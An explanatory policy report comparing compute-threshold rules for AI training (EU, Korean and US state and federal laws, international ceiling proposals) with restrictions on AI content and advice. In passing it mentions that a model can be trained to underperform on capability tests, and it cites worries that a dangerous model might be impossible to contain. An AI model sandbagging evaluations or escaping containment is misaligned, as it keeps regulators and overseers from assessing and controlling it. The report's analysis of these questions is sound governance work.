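# Screening AI models by training compute, compared with restrictions on content and advice

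## What compute screening is and what makes a rule hard to enforce

Compute screening is any rule that uses training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, to decide which training runs or releases a developer must report, test, get permission for or give up. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and that California and New York set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26. Other rules ignore the size of the training run and restrict what a finished system may produce or advise. A regulator enforcing a compute rule has to watch a small number of very large computing jobs, while one enforcing a rule on content or advice has to deal with an enormous number of exchanges between systems and their users. Which task is harder depends largely on how difficulty is defined.

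### Training compute and why it grew

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. In training, a computer repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve the model's performance. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single calculation on numbers in the format that most AI training uses.

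FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, operations per second, which measures how fast a chip or cluster runs. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Ten thousand such chips at full speed would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 operations. A law can set a threshold for either quantity. The now-rescinded US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 had one reporting threshold for training runs and another for computing clusters, and the second applied to anyone who possessed fast enough hardware, whatever they did with it.

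Developers spend more on training compute because doing so has tended to produce better models. Researchers have found that a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, falls fairly predictably as training compute increases, and they call these regularities scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models (those among the most capable of their time) has grown five times a year since 2020, while training costs have risen 3.5 times a year. For AI models in general since 2010, Epoch AI gives a growth rate of 4.4 times a year and attributes most of it to bigger budgets, with better hardware contributing less.

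Lawmakers took an interest for a different reason, mostly that training compute can be estimated before a run begins. They would prefer to regulate dangerous abilities directly, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that developers and governments often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after deployment. A company about to tie up tens of thousands of chips has to estimate how much compute it will use for its own budget, so it can give a regulator the same estimate.

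Because large training runs are expensive, a compute threshold also keeps the number of regulated firms small. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in chip time and a run of 10^26 about $70 million. They counted only the final large run, left out staff, and assumed a rather optimistic rental price. Even at these low estimates, a threshold in that range exempts most university laboratories and small companies. An outsider can also, in principle, check how much compute a developer used, because a cloud company that rents out chips can see how many a customer used and for how long without seeing the customer's data or the model's design.

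Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds but call compute only a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. How much harm a capable model does also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well a society can cope with attacks and failures, neither of which compute measures.

### Three points at which a rule can act

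A rule can apply before or during training. The regulator then has only a plan, a compute estimate and perhaps a partly trained model to examine, so it can ask for notice, security against theft or a risk assessment. Under some proposals, it can also refuse permission.

A rule can also apply before release, when the model exists and evaluators can test it. A company may use a model internally long before any customer sees it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published proposals on 30 November 2026 that covered both internal use and release. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he called for mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or deploy them internally, and for independent testing backed by government authority to block a model.

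Finally, a rule can apply each time a model answers a user. Engineers call this stage inference, and the computation it takes is inference compute. Restrictions on content and advice apply at this stage because any breach occurs in the answer, whereas compute screening applies at training and release. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, surveyed the EU's AI Act, the rescinded US order and the UK's non-statutory approach and found that none attaches an obligation to inference.

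The separation is imperfect, because a developer who must keep a model from producing forbidden material does much of the work beforehand, by training the model to refuse and by building filters and account checks around it. These measures are called safeguards, and a release rule may well require tests of them. Still, the stage at which a breach happens matters a lot in practice. A training run has one developer, but when a model answers a question, the company that trained it, the company that serves it and the person who types the question may be three separate parties, any of whom may be trying to get around the rule. Ansari adds that checking individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that checking a training run does not.

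### Filter, licence and ceiling

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. The definition does not specify how much more scrutiny to apply. A compute threshold can serve as a filter, a licence or a ceiling, and much of the disagreement about "compute thresholds" is about which of these a law should contain.

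With a filter, duties begin above the line, but the developer may carry on. Under the EU's rule, which works this way, a company whose model crosses the line must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and deal with serious risks. It may argue that its model does not pose the risk the law presumes. A draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress has the same structure. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the largest developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents. Crossing the line would not by itself stop a model. To do that, the Department of Commerce would have to go to a federal judge and show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

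A licence reverses the default, so a developer whose model would exceed the compute threshold may not proceed until the authority grants permission. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* outlines a regime in which only developers who submit to oversight may train potentially risky frontier systems. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that four included approval by an authority before training. Licensing burdens officials more than a filter does, because they must decide each application against some standard of what is safe enough.

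Nobody may exceed a ceiling, so companies don't apply for permission and officials don't have to judge particular models. The rule then depends entirely on where the limit is set. A filter set too low makes some companies do unnecessary paperwork, but a ceiling set too low prevents useful models from being built, and one set too high misses the models it was meant to ban. Heim and Koessler conclude that, other things equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold.

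The literature uses terms such as "ceiling" loosely. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper advocating that governments be able to pause AI development, mentions 10^25 FLOP as an "initial ceiling", but crossing it would trigger higher scrutiny, so it works as a filter. A prohibition also need not mention compute. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would, according to Common Dreams, permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. Any such ban has to specify how an official would recognise a superintelligent system, and a compute ceiling is one possible, though crude, way to do that.

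### Content and advice

A content restriction forbids an AI system from producing certain material, such as sexual images of a real person who has not consented. The image itself is the offence. Someone who looks at it can usually tell what it depicts, but it doesn't show whether the person consented.

An advice restriction limits the guidance a system may give. Suppose a law bars chatbots from offering therapy. The individual sentences may be harmless, and many could appear in a self-help book. They become therapy when the system addresses them to a particular person about that person's own condition, so the rule depends on context much more than the ban on images does.

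"Advice" also covers help with weapons, which differs from therapy, law or medicine in more than the stakes. In those three fields, the person at risk is normally the one asking. The questions are very common and mostly sincere, and good answers help people, so a system that refuses too readily does harm. It is hard to say where general information stops and professional advice starts. With weapons, the person asking may intend to harm others, and someone who does has every reason to disguise the request as schoolwork or vaccine research. Some of the same knowledge is useful to real students and vaccine researchers. Weapons rules also have less room for failure, since a therapy rule that fails once in a thousand conversations may still be decent, but one failure may be too many when the subject is a pathogen.

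Restrictions on content and advice have no natural connection with training compute. Heim and Koessler argue that models of any size can infringe copyright and privacy, so the corresponding duties should apply to all general-purpose models. The same reasoning applies to sexual images, because generating them does not require a frontier model.

### Five tests of difficulty

To assess thresholds, Bommasani and colleagues suggest looking at how early a quantity can be measured, how complex and how standardised its measurement is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Comparing thresholds with restrictions on content and advice requires a somewhat wider list of five tests: drawing the line, measuring, detecting a breach, resisting evasion, and administering the rule lawfully at bearable cost.

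Legislators have to define what a law covers clearly enough that people can tell in advance whether it applies to them. "More than 10^26 operations" does this well, and "therapy" does it badly. A clear threshold may still be arbitrary, because risk rises gradually while the threshold is a single fixed number.

Once a rule draws a line, someone must be able to establish where a particular case falls in order to enforce it. Compute is a quantity, though people disagree about what to include in it, whereas assessing advice takes judgement, and two competent reviewers may judge the same answer differently. Measures more closely tied to ability than compute tend to be harder to compare. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a form of pretraining loss as a shared yardstick for the industry. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the idea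 but objected that scores vary with the data set and with how text is split into units.

Measuring a training run is a different task from detecting a breach. An inspector might be able to count the operations in a known run exactly and still not know that another company has secretly carried out a larger one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the regimes it examined rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to confirm that the figures are right or that developers have disclosed every relevant run. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that when companies decide for themselves whether a rule covers them, many may conclude that it does not. Some breaches of rules on content and advice are also easier to detect than others, because the victim of a fake sexual image may find it and complain,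 while someone who has obtained help with a weapon will not.

A rule resists evasion when people who know it and want to get around it can't keep what they want while staying formally within the law or out of its reach. Heim and Koessler think compute does fairly well here, because a developer who cuts compute but uses the same methods ends up with a weaker model, whereas a developer might lower a score on a particular benchmark without losing much real ability. Ansari is less confident and says developers could stay under the threshold by building on existing models or by spending more compute at inference. Rules on answers can be evaded with open-weight models, because anyone can download the parameters and retrain the model so that it no longer refuses. After that, only controls outside the model remain.

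The last test, administration, covers staff, money, legal powers and the rights of the people the rule affects. A proposal can pass every technical test and still fail this one. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility and expressly set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, which can be considerable. A rule that requires someone to read private conversations will face privacy-law constraints. In the United States, even a duty to publish information may raise free-speech objections, though Bommasani and colleagues note that such duties are safer in court when the information is factual and uncontroversial.

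The five tests deliberately cover only how enforceable a rule is, not whether it does any good. A rule can be easy to enforce and still miss the harm. *The Closing Window* (2026) says training thresholds are effective only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold remain non-dangerous. If advanced models stop needing large clusters, enforcement suffers because regulators can no longer see the training runs. If models below the threshold become dangerous, it won't protect anyone from them, even with flawless enforcement. For example, a compute ceiling that every company obeyed would do nothing for a person whose face a small image model has put into a pornographic picture. Conversely, a ban on help with weapons directly targets the harm, and it may be worth having even if determined people sometimes get around it, provided that it stops enough of the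 others.

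## Compute thresholds as a first filter

The most developed defence of compute thresholds supports only a limited use of them. Heim and Koessler want training compute to decide which models a regulator examines, and something more precise to decide what the developer must then do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) takes much the same position, but Heim co-wrote both papers, so their agreement is less independent than it may look. On this view, many models above the threshold will turn out to be harmless, which is acceptable as long as examining them takes few resources and the dangerous models are also above the threshold.

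### Why count operations

Heim and Koessler point out that measures close to risk, such as tests of dangerous abilities, are slow, expensive and open to dispute, while measures that anyone can apply quickly, such as compute, are weaker indicators of risk. They propose that a crude measure may trigger light, provisional duties, such as notifying an authority or running tests, but that burdensome or final ones should wait for better evidence. Regulators in other fields already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and only then studies the site more thoroughly. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, though the number of users is a poor measure of the harm a platform does.

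The argument depends most on the claim that compute tracks capability, which is also its most contested claim. Heim and Koessler think capability matters in two ways. People can misuse a more capable model for worse purposes, and they also use it more widely and rely on it more, so its failures do more harm. Pistillo and colleagues add that some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Early models in the development of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic benchmark, and performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 operations. If dangerous abilities appear in the same way, the largest training runs deserve attention because nobody has yet seen what models of that size can do.

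Some researchers think these jumps are an artefact of the tests. A model may improve steadily at arithmetic, but a test that gives credit only for exactly correct answers will show no improvement until the model is close to getting whole answers right. Pistillo and colleagues reply that the exact result is often what matters, as with how often a self-driving car crashes. This seems a good answer for a regulator, because a smooth underlying curve gives warning only if the regulator knows which curve to watch and where on it the harm begins.

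Larger models have also done worse than smaller ones on a few tasks, although on some of these, performance improved again with still more compute. Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds may soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept that the proxy is crude but answer that her criticism neglects the limited role thresholds should have. This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because a later test can release those, but it is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, which no later stage will examine. Pistillo and colleagues describe one such model, MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules. When researchers used it to look for toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Heim and Koessler would leave specialised tools of this kind mostly to other laws.

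Compute also has practical advantages, as it is a single quantity that can be compared across different hardware and software. Parameters are also easy to count, but their number is a worse guide because some designs add parameters without adding much ability, and developers can remove parameters from a finished model with little loss. When Heim and Koessler wrote, there was no standard method of counting compute, but they considered the details unimportant because the compute used for the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. That is reassuring for models far above a threshold, but the details will matter a great deal to a company planning a run close to it.

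An early estimate also lets a developer secure a model against theft from the first day of training if the run will cross the compute threshold, whereas a capability threshold can't apply until there is something to test. A cloud company could check a customer's compute figure using the chip-hours it already bills.

A developer can stay under a threshold by using less compute, but this weakens the model. Pistillo and colleagues identify two other ways around it. Companies may find creative ways to attribute compute to one system and not another, and they can rent chips in a country with looser rules. Pistillo and colleagues note proposals to monitor runs below the threshold too, to catch developers who split up their work.

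Finally, the high cost of large training runs helps keep small developers below the threshold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million, and researchers have estimated that Google's Gemini Ultra cost between $70 million and $290 million. This protection weakens over time. Heim and Koessler cite research finding that the performance per dollar of machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years, so the firms a fixed threshold was meant to exempt can gradually afford to cross it. To prevent this, California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the compute also cost more than $100 million.

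Direct tests of a model and "effective compute" both track capability more closely than training compute does. Heim and Koessler want direct tests in the second stage, when officials have only a few models to deal with. They advise against using them in the first stage because failing to find an ability does not prove that the model lacks it, small changes in wording can shift the scores, and a developer can choose favourable tests or train the model to do badly on them. Effective compute adjusts for better algorithms by estimating how much compute older methods would have needed to reach the same performance. AI companies use it internally to decide when to run safety tests. Heim and Koessler advise against using it in law for now, because there is no agreement on which kind of performance to use as the reference, and verifying the result may require access to a company's trade secrets.

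### Where to put the line

A threshold can be set above, among or below the most capable models of the day. In 2024 Heim and Koessler placed this frontier between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. A threshold above the frontier affects very few companies and focuses on the models about which least is known, but it may miss models that are already dangerous. Setting it below the frontier leaves a margin of safety but burdens developers whose models pose no serious risk.

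The choice of threshold also has to allow for improvements developers make after the main training run, through further training on selected examples, better prompting and access to tools. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute, and Pistillo and colleagues give a range of 5 to 30. Both papers therefore suggest that a regulator might set the threshold lower than today's models seem to require, and Heim and Koessler suggest a margin of roughly a factor of ten.

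Any threshold a legislature picks will need revision, and it isn't obvious in which direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because a given ability then takes less compute. But they also bring more universities and small companies within reach of the old threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Raising it also makes sense if experience shows that models above it are safe, or if society gets better at defending itself. Officials can decide on revisions case by case, or a law can make the threshold adjust automatically, for example by setting it at one tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far.

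If legislators set a compute threshold above the best current models and nobody adjusts it, ordinary frontier models will eventually cross it. When Heim and Koessler wrote in July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations. If training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI reports, the frontier they described would pass 10^26 within roughly a year.

### The European sequence

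The EU's AI Act applies its threshold to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under Article 51, such a model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Officials would find this difficult to establish for each model, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total, unless the company that puts it on the market shows otherwise.

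Article 52 then requires the provider to notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most. The duty applies as soon as the provider knows that the model will exceed the compute threshold, which can be before training is complete.

The provider may argue in its notification that its model is an exception and does not pose systemic risk. The additional duties apply unless the Commission accepts this argument. Heim and Koessler consider this option very important because without it, the duties would depend on training compute alone, which is a crude measure.

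The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those the threshold is meant to catch. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in the Act's Annex XIII include the model's size, the quality and amount of its training data, its number of users and its market reach. The Act presumes that reach to be high once the model has 10,000 registered business users in the Union. A provider can ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after the decision. Designation is slower and easier to dispute than counting operations, but it lets the EU examine models that the threshold misses, provided someone notices them.

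Article 55 requires a provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. These duties come on top of the documentation and copyright duties that Article 53 imposes on providers of general-purpose models of any size. Reducing risks and securing the model are heavier demands than Heim and Koessler would normally base on compute alone. They reconcile the Act with their theory by looking to the codes of practice, detailed guidance under Article 56 that providers can follow to show compliance. A code can require stronger measures from providers whose models behave alarmingly in tests than from other providers. Whether the EU uses compute only as a first filter therefore depends a good deal on what the codes contain.

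Article 51 also lets the Commission change the threshold, through a procedure for amending technical parts of a law. Rijo's account of the rules in 2026 still gives the original figure of 10^25. Heim and Koessler, however, read the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities as referring to the most advanced models at any given time, which implies that the Commission should move the threshold as those models advance. They also think the instructions for revising it are probably confused in mentioning "increased hardware efficiency". More efficient hardware lets more developers afford to cross the threshold, but it doesn't make a model trained with 10^25 operations more dangerous.

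South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, leaves the training-compute threshold to a decree, which sets it at 10^26 floating-point operations. Operators of systems above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and maintain a way of monitoring and responding to safety incidents.

### From an executive order to state laws

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first American compute threshold, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers had to tell the government about current and planned training, describe how they protected the models against theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The order did not require red-teaming, though Heim and Koessler expected that a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible.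 In September 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a rule to put the reporting into effect, but President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, before the rule was final.

The order set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as gene and protein sequences. Heim and Koessler are unsure that this makes sense. Specialised biological tools need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so the rule could cover a great many laboratories, and data quality matters much more to what these tools can do. Pistillo and colleagues add that an inspector may find it hard to verify how much of a model's training data was biological.

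State laws set the compute thresholds now in force in the United States. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations. Every developer of a model above that threshold must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and must follow it. The state does not prescribe which tests the framework should contain or how dangerous a model may be.

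New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version closely follows the Californian law, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring independent compliance audits every year from 2028, according to *United States*, Tam's overview of frontier AI rules. Auditors can check whether a company did what it said, which is impossible to tell from the company's website.

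A similar bill, HB 286, failed in Utah in 2026. It would have used the same threshold of 10^26 operations and placed its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent and died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed".

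### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has not passed a law of this kind, but a detailed bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other substantial changes. It also classifies developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years, including those of affiliated companies. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, while a "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

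Each tier adds duties to those of the tier below. Every frontier developer would publish a report on a model's abilities, intended uses and risks when releasing it, and would report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary in the Department of Commerce. A large developer would also register, publish and follow a risk framework, report catastrophic risks from models it uses only internally, and pay for an independent audit each year. A very large developer would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body that the under secretary licenses and that can access the company's unredacted records at any time.

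The auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, while the verification organisation judges whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a demanding job for a private inspector, who would have to estimate both the good a model will do and the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

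Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use only after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors. Crossing the compute threshold would not be enough. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding, and the developer could challenge either in court. The government would therefore use compute to choose which developers to watch, but would need evidence about a particular model to intervene, which is very close to what Heim and Koessler recommend.

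The bill departs from their advice in its procedure for changing the thresholds. The under secretary would have to review them at least every two years but could only raise them. The review criteria include advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are the main technical reason for lowering a threshold. If developers learned to reach dangerous abilities with 10^25 operations, the under secretary could publish that conclusion but could not lower the threshold without a new act of Congress. The bill also has no equivalent of the European power to designate a model below the threshold. A threshold that can only rise will protect small companies from expanding regulation, which may well be the purpose, but both choices make it harder to fix a threshold that misses dangerous models than one that creates needless paperwork.

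The bill has not advanced far. In September, LegiScan's tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), listed no action after the bill's introduction and referral to two committees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported the same month that no AI bill from the summer's committee work had reached the House floor. Supporters had hoped for a hearing in November, but press coverage at the end of that month mentions none. On 19 November, Trahan's office released a summary of a revised bill. The July version would have barred states from imposing their own new obligations on frontier developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors aimed that clause at the laws of California, New York and Illinois. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the revision would preserve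 state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, so it was unclear whether the compute threshold and the spending tiers would change.

The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, expects Representative Frank Pallone to take over the bill's lead committee. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees support in both parties for binding rules on frontier developers. It considers the rules' scope and timing uncertain, however, while a Republican holds the White House.

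### The instruments side by side

| Instrument | Compute threshold | What it requires above the threshold | Revenue or spending test | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notification, model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | None; reach in the market can support designation below the line | In force |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 | Risk assessment and reduction, incident monitoring | None for these duties | In force since January 2026 |
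| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for mainly biological data | Reports on training, security and test results | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Release reports and incident reports; published framework for large developers | More than $500 million a year for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Much as in California | More than $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
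| Illinois, SB 315 | Not confirmed | Annual independent audit of compliance | Not confirmed | Enacted; audits begin in 2028 |
| Utah, HB 286 | 10^26 | Safety plan and incident reports | At least $500 million a year for the heaviest duties | Failed in 2026 |
| US FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | 10^26 | Release reports and incident reports; framework and audit for large developers; licensed verification for very large ones | $50 million revenue and $1 billion spending; $5 billion and $10 billion for the top tier | Not law; under revision |

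The compute thresholds are much more alike than the duties they trigger. Among the laws in force, California's is essentially a disclosure law, and New York's will be too when it takes effect. A company may test its models because it has promised to, but neither state requires a particular test or sends anyone to check. The EU requires testing and obliges the provider to act on the results, and South Korea likewise requires risk assessment and mitigation. Illinois adds an outside auditor, who checks compliance but does not necessarily judge whether a model is safe. Only the FRONTIER Act would combine disclosure and audit with an outside judgement on whether the precautions are adequate, and it would apply that judgement only to the richest developers.

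By Heim and Koessler's standard, the lighter a duty is, the less it matters that compute is a crude guide. A company that California's threshold catches unnecessarily has to write some documents, which is a small burden given how easy the rule is to apply. The burden of the same mistake is heavier in Europe, where the company must evaluate and secure the model unless it can persuade the Commission to exempt it. But a state that requires only documents has no second stage in which officials sort the dangerous models from the harmless ones. It leaves most of the further scrutiny to developers and to whoever reads what they publish.

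## Compute licences and ceilings

In California, a developer can release a new model that behaves alarmingly in tests as long as the developer publishes the required documents and follows its own safety framework. Some researchers and legislators think developers should not be left to decide whether to release such a model. They want to require a public authority's permission for large training runs or releases, or to ban runs above a certain size.

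### Reasons for acting before training

Supporters of this view doubt that tests can establish that a model is safe. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* contrasts AI with aviation, where engineers can calculate risks from past accidents and known faults. Nobody has such a record for advanced AI, and an evaluator can test only for dangers that somebody has thought of. Evaluators cannot settle the question by inspecting the model itself, because a trained network is mostly an enormous set of numbers that nobody can interpret, as Aguirre notes in *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work towards superintelligence (AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks), adds that test results carry over poorly to real use.

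Tests of a finished model may also come too late. MIRI thinks a sufficiently dangerous model might be impossible to contain once it exists, even if it has no customers. In MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) worry particularly about models that can do AI research. A company could use one internally to find more efficient training methods, which would make up for limits on hardware. Governments would also have to control how people run such a model, which is more intrusive than controlling training.

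Chips are easier to control than models. Software spreads easily and costs almost nothing to copy, as *Keep the Future Human* notes, and a developer that has published a model's parameters can't take them back. Scher and colleagues would leave existing open-weight models in use and limit only further training of them. Advanced chips are expensive physical objects whose production depends on very few companies. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft, Nvidia designs most of them and TSMC manufactures them on machines that only ASML makes.

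These reasons support a ceiling better than a licence. If tests miss dangers in finished models, an official who must decide about a model that doesn't exist yet has even less to go on. Scher and colleagues partly avoid this problem by having inspectors check methods. Where their treaty allows training with permission, a run may use only techniques on an approved list. An inspector therefore has to recognise an unfamiliar algorithm, which is easier than predicting what it will produce. But new methods, including safer ones, have to wait until somebody adds them to the list.

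### A release gate in the US Senate

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would require developers to deal with the government before releasing large models. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2025. It covers any system trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, regardless of the developer's size.

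The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up an evaluation programme, including tests by teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers. Developers would have to take part and give the department what it asked for, which could include a model's code, training data and parameters. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying, and the penalty would be at least $1 million for each day of violation.

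Under the bill, a developer can deploy a model only if it takes part in government testing and supplies materials. The bill doesn't require the tests to be finished first or the model to pass them, and it gives the department no power to refuse a release. A developer whose model performed very badly would receive a formal report on the risks and could then release the model without breaking this law. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described the bill as forcing developers to submit models for government testing before they reach the market, which makes it sound stronger than it is.

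The bill also does not forbid internal use. It defines deployment as giving someone access outside the developer's custody, which includes publishing an open model. The duty to take part begins earlier, once someone has taken steps to start a covered training run, so officials could request information during training. But a company that cooperated could use the model for its own research indefinitely, which is the use that most worries Scher and colleagues.

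The minimum fine comes to $365 million a year. A company with many billions in revenue might pay that rather than comply, though the bill sets no maximum.

The programme could eventually lead to real licensing. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on certification and licensing. The department would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, and the bill names nationalisation as one of them. The Secretary could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only after a joint resolution approving it became law. This prevents officials from quietly extending their own powers, but a threshold that proved too high would also stay in place until Congress acted.

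The bill has not become law. In June 2026, LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, listed no action since the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

### International ceilings

A developer can usually get around a national ban by moving abroad, so *Keep the Future Human* argues that prohibitions should mostly be set by international agreement. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to draft such an agreement, and it borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. No such treaty is in force, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for the one they propose does not yet exist.

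Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which include numerical limits. Their table separates strict limits, above which an activity is forbidden, from regulated ones, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Some limits apply to a cluster's speed as well as to training compute.

| Proposal | Run forbidden above | Run regulated above | Cluster forbidden above | Cluster regulated above |
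|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for further training of an existing model | 10^22 FLOP | No limit | 16 H100 chips, about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 FLOP | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

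The figure for *Toward a Global Regime* is doubtful. Koopmanschap, who co-wrote the white paper, lists 10^25 as a strict limit, but the paper uses it as a filter.

The other three proposals would each regulate training over a hundredfold range of compute and forbid it above that range. Scher and colleagues start the range at 10^22, while Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) start it at 10^25.

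The lower ceiling is deliberately below what developers can already do. A training run of 10^24 operations costs around a million dollars, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded that limit by mid-2025. MIRI doesn't think those models are dangerous in the relevant sense. It chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, and because it expected an agreement to need one or two years to take effect. The estimate MIRI uses is that better algorithms would cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three to nine in that time. That accounts for at most a factor of ten in the thousandfold gap between the proposals, and most of the rest is due to caution.

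The two ceilings at 10^27, by contrast, are ten to a hundred times higher than the frontier that Heim and Koessler described in 2024. They forbid the next step up in scale and leave the existing range to licensing. *A Narrow Path* aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, and to use the time to build stable international institutions and a science of AI that stays under human control. If training compute grows fivefold a year, however, the largest runs will pass 10^27 between late 2025 and mid-2027, and the ceiling would then stop ordinary successors to current models.

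Aguirre also counts more computation than the others do. The *Keep the Future Human* appendix includes in a model's training compute all the computation that went into its data. If another AI model generated the data, the count includes the computation behind that model too, and so on back to the point where a human made a significant change. A developer that relies heavily on AI-generated data would reach 10^27 much sooner under this rule than if it counted only its own training run.

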